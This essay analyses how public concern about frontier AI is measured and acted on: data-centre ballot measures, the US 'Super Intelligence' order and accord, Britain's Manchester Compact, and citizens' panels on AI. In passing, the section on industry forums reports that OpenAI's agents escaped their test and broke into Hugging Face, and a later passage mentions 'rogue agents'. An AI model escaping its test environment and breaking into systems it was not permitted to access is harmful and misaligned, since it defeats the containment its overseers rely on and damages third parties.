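A ballot records how many people want a measure but not their reasons, which matter more than the total to anyone who wants to learn what the public thinks about frontier AI.

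In an invented example, 100 people vote on a limit that would block a proposed data centre. Thirty-five object to the project because they expect higher power bills, 20 because of water use and noise, and 15 because they fear frontier AI. The other 30 accept it. The limit passes by 70 to 30, and a newspaper could fairly report a landslide against an AI data centre, although only 15 of the 70 voted for the limit because they feared frontier AI.

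If the developer had guaranteed before the vote that household bills would not rise, and all 35 people who were worried about bills had believed it, the project would have won by 65 to 35. It would still have won if only 21 of them had changed sides. If the developer had instead promised never to train a frontier model in the building, the limit would still have passed by 55 to 45, even if the promise had satisfied all 15 people who feared frontier AI.

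A council that misreads such a result can therefore respond to the wrong problem. If it treats the landslide as fear of AI and asks for safety tests, most of the objectors will be as unhappy as before. If it treats the vote as a complaint about bills and negotiates a guarantee, the project will go ahead and the concerns of the 15 who fear frontier AI will not be addressed, even though their side won.

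One Harwood voter's account supports the idea that a guarantee can change the result. Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center* reports that Mark Kerkvliet, who has lived in the town for forty years, came round to the data centre after the local power cooperative told him the project would not raise bills. He said it was good for the town, and that his view had nothing to do with liking data centres or AI.

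The national exit poll gives similar evidence. MeteoWeb's *Data center, l'America vota contro i colossi tecnologici* (2026) reports that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community, while 57% thought AI would do society more harm than good. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of voters would oppose a local data centre without thinking that AI does more harm than good. The true share is probably higher, since some people who think AI does more harm than good may still welcome a data centre's tax revenue. The 57% figure covers all kinds of AI and harm, so it is weak evidence of concern about frontier systems in particular.

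In the same poll, 23% called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. This contrasts with the September poll, in which AI came last of 13 issues. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so a voter who cared only about electricity prices could answer "crucial". It is also easier to call a subject important than to rank it above the economy.

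Campaigners have offered their own interpretations of the votes. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, along with rising energy prices. Lori Lodes of Climate Power said the issue "defined affordability". Nazzaro and Frazin quote both in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and each explanation suits the speaker's own cause. WVXU's environment reporter heard mainly about electricity bills, followed by noise, pollution, water and secrecy. A council that wants to know which explanation fits its town should survey residents about their reasons before negotiating with a developer.

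### Who controls the question

Whoever writes the proposal decides what voters can choose between. The Coweta County measure would repeal the rezoning for a $17 billion project and also ban every other data centre in the county (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center*, 2026). A resident who objects to this project but would accept a small data centre elsewhere cannot express that view on the ballot.

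The campaigners who draft a measure often don't write the description that voters read, and a short description can mislead both voters and the people who later interpret the result. In Harwood the town wrote the description, and Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, said that with the town's wording "even I would’ve voted no". The mayor, who opposed the measure, called the language of the proposal itself imprecise. In Urbana the county elections board described the measure as one to "prohibit construction of data centers", according to K99.1FM's *ELECTION 2026* (2026), although WVXU reports that it applies only above 7.5 megawatts. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* then listed Urbana among the outright bans.

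The meaning of "yes" and "no" varied between ballots. In Boulder City, Nevada, the council asked voters whether to allow data centres, so opponents had to vote no, while in most Ohio towns they had to vote yes. To add up the results, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorts every answer into "restrict" or "allow". This is sensible, but it groups support for a permanent ban with support for a new hearing requirement.

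Officials and judges also influence which questions reach voters at all. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists several that officials or courts had stopped or held up by April:

- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A residents' group was still challenging that decision in court.
- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that a tax-incentive ordinance was not open to a referendum.
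- In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners wanted to overturn, so there was nothing left to vote on. The mayor noted that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

A court ruling can also lead to a vote. Ottawa's commission took no action on the residents' petition, and the measure reached the ballot only because two residents sued and won in October.

High turnout in one election can make it harder to get a measure onto a later ballot. Conserve Ohio wants a statewide amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, and needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the latest race for governor. High turnout in November raised that requirement from 413,387 to more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The group had collected about 150,000 signatures.

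### A town can block a building but not a training run

Local governments control zoning, and often water connections and tax incentives, within their borders, so a town can refuse a data centre. But an AI company can carry out a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, wherever it has enough suitable chips, including in another town, state or country. The company decides when the run starts, what safety tests the model must pass and whether to stop. None of the 41 measures gave voters a say in these decisions.

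The local limits may still slow AI down if there are enough of them. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) argues that they could substantially affect AI capacity, and Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. So far the direct effect looks small. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. These figures probably understate the resistance, because a developer may give up before any ban passes. Heatmap estimates that local opposition has led to the cancellation of projects worth more than $260 billion. However, state law often protects projects already approved, and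 WVXU expects most of those in Ohio to go ahead.

A power cap is a poor way to single out frontier AI. It applies equally to a centre that trains the most capable models and one of the same size that stores films. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under a 25-megawatt cap. One of the Ottawa organisers would welcome this, and suggested that neighbouring towns each take a 25-megawatt centre. Her plan would share the local burden fairly, but it would do nothing for voters who fear what the models might do.

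Limits on new data centres may also help the companies that already have large ones. The National Law Review expects existing sites to face less competition and perhaps to command higher rents. Piqua residents who vote to keep the next giant data centre out of town could therefore make Meta's approved one more valuable, and they have no vote on what Meta trains there.

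## Leader-driven responses by governments and companies

The head of an AI company can decide when a training run starts, which no town can do, and a head of government can at least ask for a delay. Both kinds of leader acted in the autumn of 2026, mostly by announcement and without waiting for new laws.

### A new name, an accord and a task force in Washington

Axios reported in mid-September that President Donald Trump thought the only "guardrail" AI needed was a strong, smart president. He had also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Even so, on 29 September he hosted a White House lunch for nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to discuss the risks.

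Hours later Trump signed an executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Existing regulations and contracts keep the old words. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the full text, says the order was also meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% wanted stricter guardrails.

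The order defines SI as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so it creates no new legal category and no safety duty. It also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. For now, the official term covers far more than superintelligence in the usual sense, which is what the Sanders and Casar bill would ban. Someone used to the official meaning could easily think the bill would ban all AI. Anyone who writes a survey question or an assembly's mandate in the United States should therefore define the term in the text.

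The accord signed the same day has more to do with safety. Its signatories are Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
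- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. The accord is voluntary for now and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is roughly what the administration intended. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working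 with AI companies instead of regulating them.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, along with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It will also look at how companies report breaches and hacks, and how the government could use its existing powers to address them. Its report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, or nearly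 two weeks later if they began when the task force adopted its charter, which Gold (2026) reported on 15 October in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

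### Britain's cabinet committee and the Manchester Compact

On Friday 27 November a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke the next day to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. On Sunday he received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. On Monday he appeared for the first time before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' specialist committees.

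Burnham told the MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. Investigators have not yet established who was responsible. Burnham then read from the institute's letter. Its writers believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* adds that they saw no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would be enough for much more powerful systems.

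He announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and is kept out of the hands of bad actors.

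These principles are broad enough that people who disagree about a pause can support all of them. The hardest part is "what we want", because Burnham did not say how anyone would find that out.

The timetable is also loose. Burnham said that waiting to respond until the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 would be too late, yet he hopes to have the Compact agreed there. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the AI Security Institute will first propose technical standards, in time for the next G20 meeting in Miami.

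The first follow-up in December was mostly about cyber attacks. On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Burnham had told MPs that King Charles III would hold a session on AI principles at the palace that Friday, and his office promised a national cyber action plan for 9 December. The government also wants to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen fines and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would apply to hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres, but would not control how a company trains a frontier model.

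### Company heads and the call to pace the frontier

Amodei's call on 12 September for a slower pace was unusual because it covered his own company. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, though his endorsement does not commit xAI to anything.

Evaluators can find out whether a company's safety claims are true, and perhaps warn somebody if they are false, but they don't slow AI development by themselves. Their usefulness depends on what the company lets them see and publish, and the company can change those terms. Anthropic's voluntary delay of its next model, by contrast, affects the pace of development directly.

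Amodei seems to agree that promises aren't enough. In a second essay in November, he proposed principles for legislation, which IBTimes UK lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. If legislators adopted them, a body that can penalise his company would make decisions that he makes now.

### What binds, who can check and who can undo it

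The table compares the measures as they stood in early December.

| Measure | Who was consulted | What binds | Who can check | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on the term "SI" | Nobody named in the order | An instruction to federal agencies | The White House; the order gives outsiders no new right to enforce it | A later presidential order or an Act of Congress |
| US accord | Company leaders | A public promise with no legal penalty | Auditors hired by each company, and its own board | A company withdraws or stops complying |
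| US task force | Companies so far; Trump says consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations will be included | A deadline for its report | The president and his chief of staff | The president dissolves it |
| British cabinet committee and Compact | The AI Security Institute, company heads and other governments | Nothing yet on AI companies | Parliamentary committees, and the institute where companies cooperate | The prime minister or a successor drops it |
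| Company pledges | Not made public | The company's word | Embedded evaluators, on the company's terms | The company changes its mind |

As of early December, nothing in this table had created a new legal duty for any frontier developer. None of the measures records what an informed public thinks, though the task force could still do so if it surveys ordinary people as well as meeting organised groups.

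### A leader before a committee and a leader who acts by order

Burnham and Trump both acted on their own authority, but Burnham, who had chosen the day of his announcement, had to answer questions about it that same day from MPs he had not selected. The House of Commons Liaison Committee's transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), lists 15 members present and 71 questions. When the Labour MP Liam Byrne asked about companies that use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", Burnham replied by reading from the institute's letter, which the government published that afternoon. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also admitted he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet, which he would probably have left out of a speech.

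MPs can put a minister's answer on the public record, but they can't force him to answer clearly. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the minister, Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She gave him two weeks to reply and said she would publish his answer. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne, who chairs the business committee. He welcomed a hearing on AI security but said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

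Byrne, an MP, writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that a report on AI safety published two weeks before the hearing had already set out many of the prime minister's principles. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but if he is right, scrutiny by Parliament influenced Burnham's policy as well as testing it afterwards.

Trump's order went through no comparable questioning, but the law still limits it. It doesn't change any statutes, and it depends on Congress for a new legal definition. Part of the contrast comes from the two countries' constitutions, since American presidents don't normally answer questions from legislative committees as British prime ministers do. But Congress can question the officials who run the task force.

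The British measures received more scrutiny than the American ones but are weaker. The American accord commits named companies to hire auditors by a fixed date, whereas the Manchester Compact so far consists of principles for other countries to discuss. It is therefore reasonable to expect leaders both to make specific commitments and to take questions from people they didn't choose.

### The case for leaders

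Leaders can act within days. By the end of the Monday after the attack, Burnham had ordered an investigation into its cause, a review of every department's cyber defences and the new cabinet committee. The White House obtained six companies' signatures 17 days after Amodei's call. The British bill with the binding rules had not yet passed. An assembly that meets over several weekends can't respond to an attack in progress.

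Leaders can also coordinate rival companies. Each company may want to slow down but keep racing for fear that the others will overtake it. A president can bring the companies together and ask them all for the same thing by the same date. Amodei told reporters after the White House lunch that "we all need to work together", according to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. A statute would solve the problem more reliably because companies can't opt out, but they could race for months while legislators write it.

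The same fear exists between countries. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, and officials elsewhere presumably think the same. An assembly can recommend a treaty and a parliament can ratify one, but governments have to negotiate it. In *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Burnham's office describes a 9 November call on AI, chaired by the French president, in which Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. Britain's G20 presidency lets him keep the subject on the agenda for a year. Robert Booth of The Guardian, quoted in The Week, compares the role Burnham might play to Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev.

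Voters also know whom to blame. Burnham chairs the committee himself, so he can't easily blame a junior minister for a failure, whereas blame for a bad law is spread across hundreds of legislators. Weber wanted elected leaders to bear this personal responsibility. It is weaker for a second-term president who can't stand again, although voters can still punish the president's party, and it doesn't apply to the head of a company.

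### The case against leaders

A policy that rests on one person depends on what that person happens to take seriously. When Burnham took office in July, AI seemed to be a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times. Tom Ough wrote in UnHerd that it took the attack and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about it, and that the delay reflected poorly on him. The Week, which quotes both, adds that Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months. His change of mind may be to his credit, but the public had no way to bring it about sooner. Trump, who knew about the same rogue agents, blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns. Two leaders are too few to show that leaders judge AI badly, and a parliament can misjudge it too. But a member of parliament who sees the danger earlier can propose a bill or an amendment without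 first persuading the person in charge.

Successors can also easily reverse leaders' decisions. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 36-page AI order, Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), less than 15 months after Biden signed it. White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from June, presents the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as an achievement. The next president could drop the term "Super Intelligence" just as quickly. Easy reversal is useful when a measure is a mistake, but it makes leaders' decisions a poor basis for safety work that takes years. If a leader adopts an assembly's recommendations by order, members should ask when the legislature will vote on them.

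The advice behind such decisions often comes from a small circle with ties to the industry. In the same September letter, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Burnham's weekend calls to Amodei and Hassabis were sensible, since their companies know things about their models that nobody else does. But any new rules would bind those companies, so a leader who calls the two men should also call people with no stake in those rules.

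Self-policing is the most serious weakness of the American accord and of the companies' own pledges. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Listed companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets the accounting rules and a public regulator inspects the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of either. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. A company could therefore meet every deadline in December and January without the public learning whether its models are safe.

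The deadlines make the accord easier to check than a general promise to be careful. In February 2027, a congressional committee could ask each company which auditor it hired and what it let the auditor examine. A company's refusal to answer would be a good reason to write the accord's terms into law.

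## What citizens' panels on AI have done and found

Panels of ordinary people can record what an informed public thinks about AI, which the leaders' measures so far cannot do. Governments, universities and companies have convened several since 2023. The table lists the main ones in which members discussed AI with each other.

| Panel | Convenor | Members | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
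| Community forum, October 2023 | Meta, with Stanford University | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should behave | Survey answers before and after |
| Belgian panel, February to April 2024 | Belgium's foreign ministry | 60 | AI in the European Union | Nine agreed messages |
| Taiwanese assembly, March 2024 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | 447 | AI and false information on large platforms | Survey answers before and after |
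| Irish jury, September to December 2024 | IPPOSI, a group of patient and science organisations | 24 | AI in healthcare | Recommendations |
| US deliberative poll, October 2025 | Stanford University | 202 nationwide and 52 from Colorado | Automated decisions about consumers | Survey answers, compared with control groups |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | EPFL and the University of Geneva | 40 | AI in general | 20 proposals |
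| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | Stanford University, with six companies | 503 in India and the US | AI agents | Survey answers |
| EU panel, ended November 2026 | European Commission | About 150 | Democratic resilience, with AI as one topic | 23 recommendations |

None of these panels had frontier AI as its main subject. The organisers mostly asked how people wanted to use AI, or what would protect them from particular uses. The panels are good evidence that strangers can discuss AI and agree on something, but much weaker evidence of what the public would decide about loss of control, the pace of development or catastrophic misuse. The best guide to public views on those issues is what members raised without being asked.

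### The Swiss assembly of November 2025

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with researchers from the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire about AI. Of those, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers picked 40 of them by a weighted lottery, in which each volunteer's chance depended on how much the group needed people of their age, sex, education and political leaning.

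The weighting corrected the most obvious bias, which was towards people with a university education. They made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers, but 38% of the assembly. The lottery could not correct for the 90% who never answered. The organisers attribute the low response to short deadlines and a technical topic, which may have put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. Those people's views would be particularly important to an assembly on public concern.

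The 734 respondents were divided on AI in general: 37% felt positive about it, 31% negative and about 30% neutral. They were much less divided about its dangers. These are the shares who were very or extremely concerned about each problem:

- Malicious uses such as hacking: 81%
- Deepfakes and disinformation: 77%
- Loss of privacy: 65%
- AI that becomes too powerful or uncontrollable: 63%
- Job losses: 59%
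- Biased or unfair decisions: 50%

Seven in ten respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly. More respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly (57%) than trusted Swiss authorities (42%) or technology companies such as Google and OpenAI (10%). The figure for universities may be inflated, since people who distrust universities had less reason to answer a university's letter. When asked who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, 6% chose the companies and 27% didn't know. In the American survey of December 2025, 28% of voters chose the industry to oversee AI. The questions differed, but the gap is a good reason not to apply American polls to other countries.

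Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Privacy came first, chosen by 68% of respondents and making up 36.4% of answers. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI made up 21.3% of answers, which means roughly 40% of respondents chose it. Fear of losing control of AI was therefore already common before the assembly met.

#### How the members voted

The 40 members narrowed the subject in stages. On the second day, small groups wrote down the issues they thought most important and presented them to everyone. After a preference vote, there were eight clusters of issues. On the third day, each group argued for the five clusters it would keep. The assembly merged some and dropped one as a separate theme, which left five issues. Five groups then each wrote one or two objectives for a different issue.

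On the last day the groups drafted proposals, some addressed to society and some to policymakers. The whole assembly debated them, voted where it had to choose between them, and edited the wording together on a large screen. The plan was to keep two proposals for each audience on each issue, for a total of 20. The English translation of the report contains 19, because the final issue has only one proposal for society.

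The report gives no vote counts, so a legislator can't tell whether a proposal passed by 39 to 1 or by 21 to 19. In an exit survey, though, 39 of the members rated their overall satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average, and none gave a negative rating.

#### What became of the fear of uncontrollable AI

The members proposed a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow ethical rules, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also proposed a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work, and a label to certify human-made work. They wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people would keep meeting in person.

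The only proposal that bears directly on a frontier risk is for a task force of ministers, police and independent experts to fight cybercrime that AI has made worse. Even that proposal concerns crime in general more than a catastrophic attack. In the preamble, the members said that AI might be developing too fast for politics, and called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. They summed this up as "AI, good servant, bad master". But no proposal turned either remark into a measure an authority could carry out.

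The members may have cared more about other things, or thought that Switzerland could do little about models built in California. But the programme also gave them little information about loss of control. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works, the computing power and energy it needs, and Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament then discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. The report's account of the hearings mentions no session on loss of control. It also doesn't identify the cluster that the assembly dropped, so readers can't tell whether the members ever considered the subject as a separate issue.

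EPFL had an interest in the outcome too. One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL first among its examples. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have wanted the funding for good reasons. But EPFL convened the assembly and its staff gave the main expert evidence, so the members should have heard from someone who would spend the money differently before recommending it.

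EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the report as a "compass" for policymakers and civil society. The report includes a promise to publicise the proposals and explore how they could feed into future debates. It names no authority that had agreed to respond to the proposals, so the process did not guarantee that anyone would take them up.

### Belgium's panel of 2024 and the charge of "citizenwashing"

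Belgium's foreign ministry convened its panel in early 2024, while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The ministry sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 offers to take part and selected 60 people, according to the presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). They met for three weekends, each for a fee of 320 euros, and only three dropped out.

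The organisers asked for a "vision" of how AI should develop in Europe, and steered the members away from specific recommendations because technical details might soon be out of date. The members therefore produced nine broad messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them, that schools should teach children to use it critically, and that humans should stay responsible for decisions in medicine and war. Some of their supporting ideas were more pointed. They suggested a robot tax to pay for training, wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw misused AI systems from its market, and warned that a few companies had too much power over the technology.

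The members came closest to discussing frontier risks when they called for global agreements on AI and compared them with those on nuclear weapons and landmines. They thought willing countries could start without waiting for the rest. They wanted these agreements to cover ethics, including the use of AI in war, and AI's effect on the climate and social justice, but they did not list loss of control.

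The panel also wanted Europe to keep developing AI rapidly. Members worried that global agreements could slow Europe down and give other powers an advantage. These views are far from those in the American polls of 2026, but the organisers' framing may explain part of the difference. Petit and Oleart (2026) note in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers stressed Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China.

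Petit and Oleart observed all three weekends and think the panel was citizenwashing, which means consulting ordinary people to make a policy look democratic without any prospect that they will change it. They argue that the panel's brief took the further development of AI for granted, so members had no opportunity to question it. A list of suggested books and films included works by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI business. Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, and none were critics from trade unions or digital-rights groups. The organisers also changed their choice of experts for the last weekend because they thought members had become too negative about AI.

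The organisers said they didn't open with a lecture on AI because any lecture would impose a frame, which is a reasonable worry. The members also didn't simply approve existing policy. A text on the website of Press Club Brussels Europe reports "some distance" between their concerns and the EU's AI Act, particularly on deepfakes and the environment. The change of experts is much harder to defend, because organisers may correct errors of fact but the panel exists to find out members' opinions.

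The members had little chance of influencing the AI Act, since negotiators had agreed on its content in December 2023, two months before the first weekend. The ministry hoped instead to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029. A ministry representative promised to pass the messages to politicians, and in May 2024 government, EU and business representatives responded to them at a closing ceremony. The members had asked for more than a response, writing that they had done their bit and now expected decision-makers to do theirs. Petit and Oleart conclude that the organisers never designed the messages to serve a concrete policy objective. The messages were broad visions, which make it easy for a government to claim agreement without changing anything.

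### Taiwan's assembly and the law that followed

Supporters of assemblies cite Taiwan's case most hopefully, because a law followed within months. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online for an afternoon to discuss how large platforms should use AI against false information. The government had sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. Despite its name, the event was a deliberative poll. Members discussed set policy options in 44 small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after.

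According to Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time, more than 85% of the assembly's members were happy with a bundle of policies and the rest could live with it. Tang says that the government regulated online advertisements by law only two months after the assembly, and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%.

Fraud bills had reached the legislature by mid-May (Taipei Times, 2024), which fits Tang's two months. But the legislature didn't pass the main act until 12 July, nearly four months after the assembly, according to Tseng and Yang's *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*. That is still very quick for a statute. The act took effect on 31 July, according to *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024), by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

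It is less clear that the assembly caused the law. The ministry's page on the results lists no vote on a bundle of policies, though Tang may be describing another part of the process. The ministry claims only that the results "correspond to" a draft act that the cabinet had recently proposed. They could correspond because ministers listened to the assembly, or because ministers and members both knew that fake celebrity advertisements were a nuisance. The fall in scams, if the figure is right, is evidence that the law worked, but it doesn't show where the idea came from.

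The ministry matched the members by gender, age and residence. About 88% had a college or graduate degree, although Tang has described the members as a mirror of the population in education as well as in gender and residence.

Even so, the Taiwanese assembly is the one most likely to have influenced a government. It addressed a specific problem that people met every day, and the ministry that commissioned it had the power to act. On 17 April the ministry discussed the results with large international technology companies, which were positive about submitting their language models to the government's new AI evaluation centre. None of this concerned frontier risks, and it is far easier to agree on a rule about advertisements than on a limit on training runs.

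### Forums that companies pay attention to, and what they ask

Meta has taken part in the longest series of panels. Its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that the company's first full forum, on bullying in virtual worlds, involved over 6,000 people in 32 countries. Meta then turned to AI, again working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which specialises in deliberative polls.

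The 2023 forum, which asked how chatbots should behave, is the strongest of the series as an experiment. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,545 participants in four countries with a control group of 1,108 people who took no part in the discussions. A control group helps separate the effect of discussion from that of the news.

In October 2024 the subject moved to AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), participants discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. A year later Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash joined what Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* calls the first industry-wide forum. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*,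 the forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them.

A product manager would ask these questions, and they are sensible for a company that has already decided to build agents. None of them covers whether some agents are too dangerous to build or release. Eight months after the forum, OpenAI's agents escaped their test and broke into Hugging Face. A panel that had discussed only useful agents would have had no advice on what should happen next.

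Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* finds that people in the first two AI forums were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. A company can easily act on that, such as by labelling its chatbot clearly. But Meta describes the forums as a source of feedback to complement what it hears from experts, which doesn't commit it to acting on what participants say. A company could show that a forum had influenced its plans by publishing them beforehand and listing any changes afterwards.

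### Laboratories that gathered opinions

AI laboratories have also sought public views in exercises with little or no group discussion. In 2023 OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme gave grants to outside teams to test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. Some teams had people deliberate, and others collected votes or preferences. Because the programme funded methods, it produced no single public verdict for OpenAI to accept or reject.

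The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles used to train it. Participants in the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, voted on short statements online and could add their own, but they did not meet to discuss them. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for Claude, its commercial model.

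That change is small but easier to trace than anything in the Belgian or Swiss cases, because the company that convened the exercise also controlled the training. A change of this kind is also the most such an exercise can achieve, since a principle about how a chatbot treats disabled people doesn't affect whether the company trains a more powerful one.

Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 of its users, far more people than any panel has included. An AI model interviewed them one at a time, so they could explain themselves at more length than in a poll, but they did not have to answer other participants' objections. Because they all used Anthropic's product, people who refuse to use AI out of fear would be missing however many interviews the company held. A panel of 40 people chosen by lottery could easily include such a person.

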